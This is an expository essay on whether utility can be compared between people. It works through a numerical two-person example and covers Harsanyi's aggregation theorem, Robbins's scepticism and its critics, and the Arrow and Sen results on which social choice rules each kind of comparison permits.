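# Comparing utility between people, and the scaling methods used to add it up

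## Utility numbers and the missing common unit

Interpersonal comparison of utility is the attempt to weigh one person's benefit against another's, such as whether a new bus route helps its riders more than its noise harms the people living nearby. Economists, moral philosophers and designers of voting rules all face this problem, because nearly every collective decision leaves some people better off and others worse off. Adding up the gains and losses requires a common unit, but modern economics describes people mostly by their preferences, which do not come with one. The dispute is over whether a common unit exists, how one might find or construct it, and how people can exploit whichever one a group adopts.

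Comparing utility between people seems easy enough in daily life. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. But Jeremy Bentham, who made utilitarianism widely known, conceded long ago that one man's happiness will never be another man's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with this passage.

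### From rankings to numbers

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Suppose Ben likes option C best, then D, then A, then B. Giving C, D, A and B the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represents that ranking, and so does giving them 1000, 7, 6 and −50. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the order of the options. Cardinal utility also gives the relative size of the gaps between them, for example that Ben's step from B up to A is a quarter as big as his step from D up to C.

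A ranking of four certain outcomes gives no evidence about the size of the gaps between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, found that evidence in choices between lotteries. We give Ben's top outcome, C, the number 10 and his bottom outcome, B, the number 0. We then offer him a choice between D for certain and a lottery that yields C with some probability and B otherwise. He will take the lottery if C is nearly certain and D if B is nearly certain, and at some probability in between he will be indifferent. If he is indifferent when the chance of C is 60%, D gets the number 6. If he is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of B, A gets 1.

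In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) build a scale in this way out of bananas, coconuts and strawberries, and explain why the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, Ben regards A as equivalent to a 10% chance of C and D as equivalent to a 60% chance of C, so a coin toss between A and D is equivalent to a 35% chance of C. Its utility is therefore 3.5, the average of 1 for A and 6 for D.

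All this requires that a person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, she can rank any two prospects, her rankings contain no cycles, mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse her preference between them, and some probability can balance any outcome, however good or bad. Real people break these rules. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, acknowledged this, mentioning "love of danger", and relied instead on the preferences people would have under ideal conditions.

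If the axioms hold, the sizes of the gaps reflect how a person would choose. Ben's gap between D and C is 4 and his gap between B and A is 1. The first gap being larger means that he would rather toss a coin between C and B (worth 5 to him) than between A and D (worth 3.5).

But the 0 and the 10 were arbitrary. If Ben's scale had started at 50 for B and ended at 52 for C, A would be at 50.2 and D at 51.2, and the new numbers would predict all his choices equally well. The zero and the unit of Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are arbitrary, much as they are on a thermometer. Adding any constant to the numbers and multiplying them by any positive constant gives another scale that describes the same preferences.

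### Ana, Ben and the weight w

The same four options also affect a second person, Ana. A and B are tied as her favorites, and she likes C least. She is indifferent between D and a lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 10, D is therefore 2 for her.

To add Ana's numbers to Ben's, we have to decide how much a unit on Ana's scale counts relative to a unit on Ben's. If this relative weight is w, the total for each option is w times Ana's number plus Ben's.

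| Option | Ana | Ben | Weighted sum | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10w + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10w | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 2w + 6 | 7 | 8 |

If we move from A to C, Ana loses 10 of her units and Ben gains 9 of his. C therefore has the highest sum if w is below 0.9, and A does if w is above 0.9. B's sum is always one point below A's, because Ana is indifferent between them and Ben prefers A.

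D never wins. It beats A only if w is below 0.625 and beats C only if w is above 2, and no number is both. D is nobody's best option and nobody's worst, but a lottery between A and C does better. A 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C is worth 2 to Ana, the same as D, and 8.2 to Ben, who gets only 6 from D. The lottery therefore has a higher total than D at every weight, so at any given weight at least one of A and C must also have a higher total than D.

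So the choice between A and C depends on w, and neither person's preferences determine w. Ana's numbers would represent the same preferences if they were all doubled or halved, but the plain sum could then favour a different option. If they are doubled, to 20, 20, 0 and 4, the sum favours A over C by 21 to 10. If they are halved, to 5, 5, 0 and 1, it favours C by 10 to 6. For this reason Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, holds that a sum of such utilities is not well defined until someone supplies a standard of comparison between people.

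Asking Ana about more lotteries would not help, because her answers would only locate her options more precisely relative to one another. Harsanyi observed in his 1955 paper that identical preferences over uncertain prospects fix neither the zero points nor the scales of two people's utilities, so one person could still feel everything twice as strongly as the other. In the table, w = 1 looks natural because both columns run from 0 to 10, but the columns match only because each person's best option was set to 10 and worst to 0. There may be good reasons to treat people's best and worst options as equally far apart, but the lottery choices do not provide them.

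### Levels and units

Comparing utilities between people can mean comparing units or comparing levels. A unit comparison is about the size of one person's change relative to another's, as in "Ana loses more than Ben gains if the group moves from A to C." A level comparison is about who is better off, as in "Ana under C is worse off than Ben under B."

A sum of utilities requires only that units be comparable between people. Adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers moves his zero point, but it raises every option's total by 5 and so leaves the ranking unchanged. A rule that puts the worst-off person first, such as the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, requires comparing levels instead. If the numbers in the table are read as levels, the worse-off person has 1 under A, 0 under B, 0 under C and 2 under D, so maximin picks D, which can never have the highest sum. If Ben's numbers are raised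 by 5, the worse-off person has 6, 5, 0 and 2, and maximin picks A.

Harsanyi worked out that level comparisons and unit comparisons are not wholly independent. Someone who thinks utility is merely ordinal can accept level comparisons but not unit comparisons. If Ana's gains were comparable in size with Ben's, they would also be comparable with one another by way of his, and her utility would be cardinal. Someone who accepts both cardinal utility and level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons. Suppose Ana under C is exactly as well off as Ben under B, and Ana under A is as well off as Ben under C. Then her 10 units equal his 10, so w is 1 and A wins. Suppose instead that Ana under A is only as well off as Ben under D. Then her 10 units equal 6 of his, so w is 0.6 and C wins. Two judgements that Ana under one option is as well off as Ben under another are enough to settle w, provided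 there are grounds for them.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Why should anyone add utilities in the first place? Four years after Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem had cast doubt on collective rankings in general, Harsanyi's 1955 paper supplied an argument, which is separate from his better-known one about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anybody. In the form in which Greaves states it, the theorem has three conditions:

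- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking of lotteries obeys it too.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the collective.

It follows that collective value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Ana and Ben this means

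V = a × (Ana's utility) + b × (Ben's utility) + a constant,

with a and b both positive. The ratio a/b is w.

The main step in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof compares two coin tosses that decide whether Ana and Ben each get a prize. With the first coin, heads gives both of them their prizes and tails gives neither of them anything. With the second, heads gives only Ana her prize and tails gives only Ben his. Each person has an even chance of a prize either way, so neither cares which coin the group uses, and by the Pareto principle the collective must be indifferent too. Since the collective values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, the value of "both" plus the value of "neither" must equal the value of "Ana only" plus the value of "Ben only". If "neither" is set at zero, the value of both prizes together is the sum of their separate values.

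This version assumes that Ana's outcome and Ben's outcome can vary separately. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) instead works from the table of everyone's utilities, and its method also applies to the four options here. One lottery gives D with probability 1/3 and A with probability 2/3. Another gives B with probability 11/15 and C with probability 4/15. Ana's expected utility is 7⅓ from either lottery and Ben's is 2⅔, so the collective must be indifferent between them too. Once the collective has assigned values to A, B and C, its value for D is therefore fixed.

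It does have freedom about the other three. Let the collective value of B be 0 and that of A be 1. A must be higher because Ben prefers it and Ana is indifferent. Ben's utility differs by one unit between A and B, so his weight is 1. Let the collective value of C be s. Between B and C, Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 10, so s = 10 − 10w, or w = 1 − s/10, where w is Ana's weight. A collective that puts C at 5 has a w of 0.5 and prefers C to A. One that puts C at 0 has a w of 1 and prefers A to C. Both satisfy every condition of the theorem, as does any other collective with s below 10. The Pareto principle requires s to be below 10, which makes Ana's weight positive. Harsanyi's original postulate covered only the case where everyone is indifferent, and he noted that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate.

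The theorem is therefore much weaker than it first appears, though it does exclude every collective ranking with D on top. It requires a planner's ranking to correspond to some w, but it doesn't help her choose between A and C. If she already has a full ranking, she can work out w from it. Harsanyi acknowledged that his postulates leave room for other considerations to influence the relative weights, and Peitler and Schlag need extra axioms to determine them.

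Philosophers disagree about what this means for comparisons between people. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from it. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, sides with Harsanyi, who held that a rational planner must act as if she made such comparisons even if there are no facts for them to match. The Ana and Ben case seems to favour Nebel, because the number s sets the collective's rate of exchange between the two people whether or not that rate reflects anything about how well off they are.

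Someone who values equality for its own sake can also object to the conditions, because they will not be indifferent between the two coins. The first always treats Ana and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one of them ahead. Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. It is probably the most serious objection to the sum itself, since the whole argument depends on that indifference. But small violations of the principle still yield something close to a weighted sum, according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025).

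Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utility numbers derived from people's choices between lotteries need not measure their well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being. A world where two people have five units of well-being each then has more total utility than a world where one has ten and the other none, about 4.5 against 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a definite scale, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the lottery scale. Yet she grants that even if each person's lottery scale tracks their well-being perfectly, the theorem establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism and does not determine the weights.

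A normalization fixes the free unit of every person's utility so that the numbers can be added. It can divide each person's numbers by the difference between their highest and lowest, by some measure of their spread, or by what the person stands to gain from a given starting point. Any normalization that divides Ana's numbers by p and Ben's by q sets w to q/p. For Ana and Ben, it selects C if q/p is below 0.9 and A if q/p is above 0.9.

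## Robbins's case against comparing people's utilities

In the early 1930s, most English economists thought that economics itself gave a reason to move income from rich people to poor ones. By the law of diminishing marginal utility, the more of something a person has, the less they value an additional unit. These economists inferred that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving income from rich to poor raises total utility as long as it doesn't much reduce production. Lionel Robbins (1932) set out this argument step by step in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* to show where it fails.

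Suppose a rich man has £100,000, a poor man has £4,000, and each man's utility is the square root of his income in thousands of pounds. Taking £5,000 from the rich man lowers his utility from 10 to about 9.75, and giving it to the poor man raises his from 2 to 3, so the total goes up. Now suppose the rich man gets five times as much utility from any given income as the poor man would. His loss grows to about 1.27, more than the poor man's gain of 1, so the total goes down. Marginal utility diminishes for both men in both cases. The transfer raises the total only if the rich man's multiplier is below about 4. That multiplier is a comparison between the two men, and the law of diminishing marginal utility doesn't determine it.

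William Stanley Jevons, who helped build the theory of marginal utility in the 1870s, had already noticed the difficulty. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) reproduces a passage in which he supposed that one person's mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another's. If it were more susceptible only to food, her choices would show it, since she would give up more of other things to eat well. But if it were more susceptible to everything in the same ratio, her choices would not change. He concluded, "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". In the same way, doubling all of Ana's numbers changed none of her choices.

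### What observation and introspection can settle

Robbins began by arguing that economists can explain prices without comparing different people's satisfactions. When he considers buying bread at sixpence a loaf, he compares the bread with whatever else the sixpence would buy, and the baker ranks his own alternatives in the same way. Those two rankings are enough to explain the sale, so nobody has to compare the satisfaction Robbins gets from the loaf with the satisfaction the baker gets from the sixpence. If the theory of exchange did require such comparisons, its success would be some evidence for them.

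He then asked how two observers could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether someone prefers n to m at given prices, they can ask her, or offer her the choice and watch what she does. But if they disagree about whether one man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because each man may insist that his own satisfaction is greater. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and introspection tells each man only about his own mind.

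A decade later, von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced a method based on lotteries, but it would not have helped the two observers because it measures gaps only within one person's preferences.

Robbins agreed that people compare satisfactions all the time, but thought that the way they do it supported his case. Their assumptions vary with time and place, which he took as a sign that the assumptions are conventions. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as their courts assume that people in similar situations are equally responsible. Robbins thought that if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could mock him or get angry with him but could not refute him.

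So the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction has to come from outside economics. Robbins was still willing to defend it as convenient, and he firmly believed that modern societies that proceed on any other basis are unstable. He objected only to presenting it as a scientific finding. He had another objection, which would hold even if satisfactions were comparable. Showing that a policy increases total satisfaction does not show that anyone ought to adopt it, unless we also assume that increasing total satisfaction is an obligation.

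The argument from varying conventions is the weakest part of Robbins's case. Opinions would vary if comparisons were conventional, but also if they were merely difficult. People have held different beliefs at different times about the causes of disease, for example, and those beliefs were not conventions. The argument about the two observers is much stronger, and the replies to Robbins mostly concern it.

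### Meaningless, unverifiable or a value judgement

Sceptics about comparing utilities often run three different claims together. Applied to the statement "Ana gains more from the move from C to A than Ben loses", they are:

- The statement is meaningless. It is neither true nor false, so there is nothing to find out.
- The statement is unverifiable. Ana may really gain more than Ben loses, but no evidence could establish it.
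- The statement is a value judgement. Someone who makes it is deciding how much Ana's interests will count against Ben's.

A statement can be impossible to verify and still have a clear meaning and involve no moral judgement. For example, nobody can now verify a statement about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died.

Robbins argued that comparisons of people's utilities cannot be verified, and concluded that they are value judgements. In the first edition of the *Essay* he complained that the argument for transfers rests on premises that, "whether they are true or false", neither observation nor introspection could ever confirm. That wording suggests that the premises are either true or false, and so not meaningless. A page or so later he held that comparing two people's satisfactions involves "conventional valuation" and is therefore normative. In the preface to the second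 edition (1935), he summarised his view as the claim that comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact".

A change of wording between the editions also supports this. In 1932 Robbins wrote that in our hearts we do not believe people to be equally capable of satisfaction. That is a factual belief, which nobody could hold if comparisons were meaningless. In 1935 he wrote instead that we do not regard different people's satisfactions from similar means as equally valuable, which is a statement about values. He says in the preface that he added only a few remarks to this part of the book and otherwise left it unaltered, so he may not have thought the change significant.

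Robbins cannot infer that a claim is a value judgement just because it is unverifiable, as the example of Caesar's hair shows. His separate point about "is" and "ought" even counts against this inference. If "this policy increases total satisfaction" leaves open whether anyone should adopt the policy, it is not obviously a value judgement.

A more defensible version of the step starts with someone who has to choose between A and C. She will act as if w had some value, whether or not she has evidence about it. If the evidence doesn't settle w, something else must determine which value she acts on, and when the choice decides whose interests prevail, it is natural to look for a moral reason. On this version, the comparison may well be a matter of fact, but the decision to act on a particular w is partly a matter of values. The argument fails if we can make a reasonable guess at w from evidence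 that falls short of proof, as several of Robbins's critics think we can.

### How much Robbins thought was at stake

Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, reopened the question in 1938. Robbins (1938) replied in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment* that the practical implications of their disagreement were "very slender". He described his own attitude to political questions as a provisional utilitarianism, which counts each person as one and asks which policy leads to the greatest happiness. So he was prepared to make the comparison that the argument for transfers needs, but he wanted economists to acknowledge that they were adding it to their economics.

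Many later readers attributed a stronger view to him. An article on Mises Wire, a site devoted to the Austrian school of economics, points out that the 1938 comment doesn't dismiss comparisons as meaningless, and that the ban on them that people credit to Robbins really comes from Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard (1956) argued that we cannot assume equal capacity for satisfaction even as an ethical premise. He reasoned that capacities can only be equal in some unit and satisfaction has no unit, so the premise has no content.

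This would rule out both Robbins's position and Harrod's, but it doesn't seem right. A planner who declares that one of Ana's units will count for one of Ben's has stipulated a common unit, and this makes her choose A over C. She may have no good reason for the declaration, but we know what it commits her to.

Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, sorts economists into those who rejected comparisons as normative, those who agreed that they are normative but accepted them as a basis for policy, and those who considered them part of scientific economics. Judging by his 1938 comment, Robbins belongs in the second group. Many of the economists he influenced joined the first. To avoid comparisons altogether, they looked for tests of economic improvement based on whether the winners could compensate the losers.

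Robbins criticised Francis Edgeworth's work on taxation and Edwin Cannan's use of diminishing marginal utility to reconcile economics with Fabian socialism. He also criticised Irving Fisher and Ragnar Frisch for presenting statistical measures of marginal utility as more than conventions. Later in the same chapter he turned to Ralph Hawtrey and J. A. Hobson, who wanted economists to make judgements about ethical ends.

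Historians have often treated the *Essay* as an attack on A. C. Pigou, the author of *The Economics of Welfare*. *Robbins and Welfare Economics* (Backhouse 2009) reappraises it against a wider literature on welfare that includes Hobson, Hawtrey and the American institutionalists as well as Pigou. Robbins's chapter fits this wider reading, since the economists he names were not all advocates of redistribution. He objected that they blurred the boundary between economics and ethics. He still thought economists could discuss ethics, and wrote that botany is not aesthetics, but botanists may have views on the layout of gardens.

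### Inferring what other people feel

Harsanyi replied, in the same 1955 paper as his aggregation theorem, that Robbins demanded a kind of certainty we don't require elsewhere. We never observe another person's feelings directly, but we infer them from behaviour and circumstances. Harsanyi thought that if two people have similar preferences and expressive reactions, and nothing in their biology or history sets them apart, it is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis" that one of them feels everything more strongly. Scientists don't usually postulate differences that have no effect on anything they observe.

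This is a good answer to Jevons. Scientists discard hypotheses like the one that a woman feels everything a thousand times as strongly as her neighbour but resembles her in every other respect. It also casts doubt on Robbins's claim that we could not refute his visitor. If members of the two castes have similar bodies and react similarly to hunger and pain, the visitor has no support for his factor of ten.

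But there are two problems. One is that the principle applies directly only to people who are alike, and most of the comparisons we need to make are between people who differ. Ana and Ben, for example, have nearly opposite preferences. To compare them, we need general laws that connect what people are like and how they react with how strongly they feel. We could look for such laws, but we would have to assume that they hold in the same way for everyone.

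The other problem is that we don't have to assume either equal or unequal feelings. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, observes that we can decline to say how two people's preferences compare in strength. If the aim is to postulate as little as possible, declining is at least as parsimonious as Harsanyi's assumption. Rossi argues that we also lose no explanatory power by declining. The strength of Ben's preference for C over D, relative to his other preferences, helps to explain what he does, but its strength relative to Ana's preferences does not. This is close to Robbins's point about the bread.

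Rossi seems right about choices, but I'm less sure about expressive reactions, if only because a single explanation often has to cover many people.

If stronger disgust makes people grimace more, then the same law applies to a person who grimaces and a person who shrugs, and it relates the strength of one person's disgust to the strength of the other's.

Refusing to compare utilities also doesn't help someone who has to decide. Rossi discusses an example from Richard Jeffrey in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve mildly prefers tomato, and they agree on the chowder. It seems obvious that they compared the strength of their preferences. Rossi accepts that they believe they did, but argues that people can share such a belief without any fact that makes it true. In his view, treating the preferences as comparable is justified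 because it leads to a fair decision, which is a moral reason of the kind Robbins had in mind.

### Common sense and rough comparisons

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng takes examples like the soup more at face value. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng rejects the idea that people can know nothing of one another's minds and argues from common sense that they can be compared. Few people doubt that someone with a broken leg is suffering more than someone with a pinprick. Ng has also appealed to evolution. Pleasure and pain steer animals towards what helps them survive and reproduce, and humans inherited the same basic mechanisms for them from common ancestors, so large differences in people's overall capacity for feeling would need some special explanation.

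This supports rough comparisons better than exact ones. In the transfer example, total utility falls only if the rich man gets about four times as much utility as the poor man from the same income. A difference that large in the rich man's favor would be surprising.

The transfer can raise the expected total even if such differences are common. Suppose one of the two men is five times as sensitive as the other, and each is equally likely to be the more sensitive one. If the rich man is more sensitive, the total falls by about 0.27. If the poor man is, he gains 5 and the total rises by about 4.75. Robbins's visitor would deny that the chances are even, but he would then need to give a reason to think that sensitivity goes with high status.

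Ana and Ben's case is harder because the choice between A and C changes at w = 0.9. Learning that people have broadly similar capacities for feeling would not tell us whether w is 0.8 or 1. So common sense and evolution weaken Robbins's argument most where he applied it, to large transfers between very unequal incomes, and least where gains and losses are close in size.

### Comparison as part of interpretation

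The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether we can establish what each person prefers before asking how their preferences compare. To work out what someone wants from what she says and does, we have to assume that she reasons more or less consistently and that, in similar circumstances, she would have beliefs and desires similar to ours. Davidson called this the principle of charity. On one reading of him, interpreting another person therefore already puts her preferences on the same scale as our own.

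Rossi replies that charity requires less than this. To interpret Ben's choices between lotteries, we have to assume that he understands the odds and that some of his preferences are stronger than others. Those assumptions give us the 10 for C and the 6 for D, but not how many of Ana's units one of his is worth. Charity also implies only that most of the beliefs we share with other people are true, so our beliefs about comparisons could be among the exceptions.

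The reply seems to succeed, but Davidson's argument still rules out the most extreme scepticism. If we could know nothing about other minds, we could not attribute preferences to them either. Robbins himself let his two observers settle a dispute about someone's preferences by asking her, which works only if they can interpret her answer.

### Evidence that fits more than one answer

List distinguishes three conclusions a sceptic might draw. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent with both the claim and a rival. A claim is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which rival is correct. Comparisons are impossible only if we have no basis for making them. Robbins inferred from the lack of decisive evidence that "there is no way of comparing", and List thinks this inference is too quick.

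He grants the sceptic that rankings and lotteries leave comparisons open, and that much richer evidence, such as facial expressions, heartbeat or brain activity, does too. Suppose an instrument reads 20 from Ana's face when the group moves from C to A and she gains 10 of her units, and 9 from Ben's when the group moves back and he gains 9 of his. If the same feeling produces the same reading in everyone, w is 2 and A wins. But if Ana's face shows four times as much as Ben's for the same feeling, w is 0.5 and C wins. The readings fit both cases, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how feelings show up in faces, and more readings of the same kind can't provide it.

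Similarly, more than one scientific theory can fit the same observations. List borrows a comparison from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that the evidence about how people speak always fits several incompatible translations. In Quine's example, a foreign speaker says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Translators manage anyway by relying on convention and choosing the simpler scheme. Quine thought that physical theories also go beyond their evidence, but that there are facts about which physical theory is true and none about which translation is correct. List's argument doesn't depend on whether comparisons of utility are more like physics or translation in this respect.

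List proposes two non-arbitrary ways to settle a comparison. One is to assume that feelings produce the same outward signs in everyone unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is Harsanyi's principle again. The other is to pick two conditions, such as severe deprivation and having all one needs, and treat the move from one to the other as worth the same to everybody. If lotteries show that this move is worth 40 of Ana's units and 20 of Ben's, then w is 0.5 and the group should choose C.

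List describes the second method as normative, and Robbins could have accepted it on those terms. The first is harder to reconcile with his argument. Assuming that people's faces work alike is not a moral judgement. Reading faces can't prove the assumption, but researchers who study how expressions are produced could find reasons to believe or doubt it.

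## Which collective rules each kind of comparison allows

Suppose a planner accepts one of List's two methods and can compare people's utilities to some extent. In 1970 Amartya Sen began to ask which rules for ranking the options a planner can apply, given only the information she has about people's utilities. Kenneth Arrow had already answered this question for a planner who knows only how each person ranks the options.

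### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- It gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (the Pareto principle).
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
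- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

He proved that no rule meets all four. The proof is short for two people. Suppose the rule ranks A above C when Ana prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to A. Now suppose Ana's full ranking is B, A, C, D and Ben's is C, D, B, A. By independence, A still ranks above C. Both prefer B to A and C to D, so the collective ranking must be B, A, C, D, which puts B above D although Ben prefers D. By independence again, Ana gets her way on B and D however the two rank the other options. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that she always gets her way.

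If the rule had put C first, Ben would be the dictator. A tie between A and C is also impossible. Suppose both people like B slightly less than A, but Ana still prefers B to C. Then the rule ranks B below A, and therefore below C, so Ben gets his way on B and C. By the same argument he gets his way on A and C too, which contradicts the tie.

Critics of Arrow's theorem have mostly targeted independence, the condition that extends a verdict from one set of rankings to others. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) blames logical positivism's influence on mid-century economics for Arrow's decision to impose it. Peitler and Schlag retell Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, and if we consider only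 how the children rank x and y, we cannot distinguish this case from one in which the fifth child would merely lose a toy.

The example shows that some information is missing, and we could supply it in two ways. We could look at how the children rank other options, such as ones in which one of the first four dies. This relaxes independence, and Peitler and Schlag show that one way of relaxing it leads to zero-one scaling. Or we could keep independence and allow direct comparisons between the children, so we can say that the fifth child's loss is far greater than anyone else's gain. Sen took the second approach.

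### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Sen showed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't help if we can't compare them between people, even though they contain more information than rankings.

The argument relies on an invariance requirement. If two sets of numbers describe the same facts, the planner must reach the same ranking from both. The zero and unit of each person's utility are arbitrary, so her ranking of A and C must not change when we rescale Ana's numbers, Ben's, or both in different ways.

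Independence now means that the planner may use only people's utilities for the two options she is comparing. Ben's utilities for A and C are 1 and 10. Cubing his utilities turns these into 1 and 1000, which preserves the order of his options but distorts the gaps between them. Multiplying by 111 and subtracting 110 gives the same two numbers, and that is a permitted rescaling. A permitted rescaling can match any order-preserving change in this way, since a straight line can always pass through two points. The planner must therefore ignore everything about the two numbers except their order, as in Arrow's framework.

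A third option would show the difference between cubing and rescaling. Ben's utility for B is 0, which stays at 0 if we cube it and becomes −110 if we rescale it. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) makes the general point that a meaningful comparison of gains needs at least three measurements, and independence allows only two.

They also showed that a milder independence condition doesn't help. Suppose the ranking of any three of our four options may depend on people's utilities for those three but not for the fourth. Take two situations in which Ana's and Ben's utilities for A and B are the same but those for C and D differ. We can construct a third situation that matches the first on A, B and C and the second on A, B and D. The ranking of A and B must then be the same in all three situations, so it can't depend on C or D. The planner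 gains something only if the ranking may depend on utilities for all four options.

Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would also hold if the collective ranking itself had to be cardinal. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved this in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* for continuous rules, which roughly means rules where small changes in people's preferences don't make the collective preference jump. Without continuity, the conjecture is false. Peitler and Schlag cite this result and Hylland's 1980 comment on that paper as evidence that assuming von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences does not avoid the impossibility.

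Harsanyi's weighted sum uses cardinal utilities and has no dictator, but it doesn't contradict Arrow's and Sen's results. His theorem is about one group of people whose preferences are fixed, whereas their conditions also cover what the planner would do if those preferences were different. If someone doubles all of Ana's utilities, the planner must halve Ana's weight w to reach the same verdict. To know this, she has to recognise that the scale has changed and Ana hasn't, which she can't do from Ana's utilities for A and C alone.

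### What each comparison adds

If some comparisons between people are meaningful, fewer rescalings are harmless, so more rules pass the test. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey the results for most of the cases below, and d'Aspremont and Gevers cover unit comparisons. All the rules satisfy independence and the Pareto principle. The last three rows also require anonymity, which excludes dictators because the verdict must stay the same if people trade places.

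| What the planner knows | Rescalings that change nothing | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparisons | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal utility, no comparisons | A positive multiplier and a constant, separately for each person | Dictatorship |
| Ordinal utility, comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin and other rules that follow one rank; leximin |
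| Cardinal utility, comparable units | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | The sum of utilities |
| Cardinal utility, comparable units and levels | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | The sum of utilities; leximin; some rules that weight people by rank |

Leximin is a refinement of maximin. It compares the worst-off people under two options and, if they are equally well off, the second worst-off, and so on.

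The choice between A and D shows how the sum arises. If one of Ana's units is worth one of Ben's but we can't compare their levels, only changes in utility matter, because anyone's zero point can move. From A to D, Ana loses 8 and Ben gains 5. Now suppose a third option, E, gives Ana 5 and Ben 6. From A to E, Ana loses 5 and Ben gains 5, so we can move their zero points until A gives Ana 5 and Ben 0, and E gives Ana 0 and Ben 5. By anonymity, A and E are tied. Ana prefers E to D and Ben is indifferent, so E beats D, and therefore A does too. The same steps work for any two options, and the one with the larger sum always wins. Roberts gave a related result in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980). Without anonymity, a weighted sum with any fixed w would also pass the invariance test.

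Suppose instead that we can compare only levels. The utilities in our table, from highest to lowest, are 10, 6, 2, 1 and 0. We could also write them as 7, 6, 5, 1 and 0, since we know only their order. The sum for A would then fall from 11 to 8 and the sum for D would rise from 8 to 11, so the sum no longer ranks them consistently. Maximin still picks D with either set of numbers, because the worse-off person has 1 under A and either 2 or 5 under D.

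Rules based only on levels can give extreme results in larger groups. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider conflicts between two people, one of whom is worse off than the other under both options, while nobody else is affected. They assume anonymity and that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the result. Under a rule based only on levels, either the worse-off person then wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. Adding a minimal condition of equity excludes the second possibility and leaves leximin. Under leximin, the worst-off person prevails even against everyone else combined. Many people would object if she would lose almost nothing and a million others would gain a great deal. But a planner who can compare only levels can't state that objection, because it requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses.

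The sum has the opposite defect, since it takes no account of who is badly off. D'Aspremont and Gevers pointed out that this follows from the information the sum uses, because moving each person's zero point separately makes it impossible to compare levels. They found that the sum and leximin satisfy all the same conditions they studied, apart from the comparisons allowed. They doubted that needing less information was a reason to choose leximin, because they thought that once we allow any comparisons between people, it is natural to compare both levels and differences.

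Even then, the rule must either be leximin or rank options by their sum of utilities whenever the sums differ, provided that there are at least three people, indifferent people have no influence, and the rule meets the minimal condition of equity. These conditions exclude the rank-weighted rules in the table.

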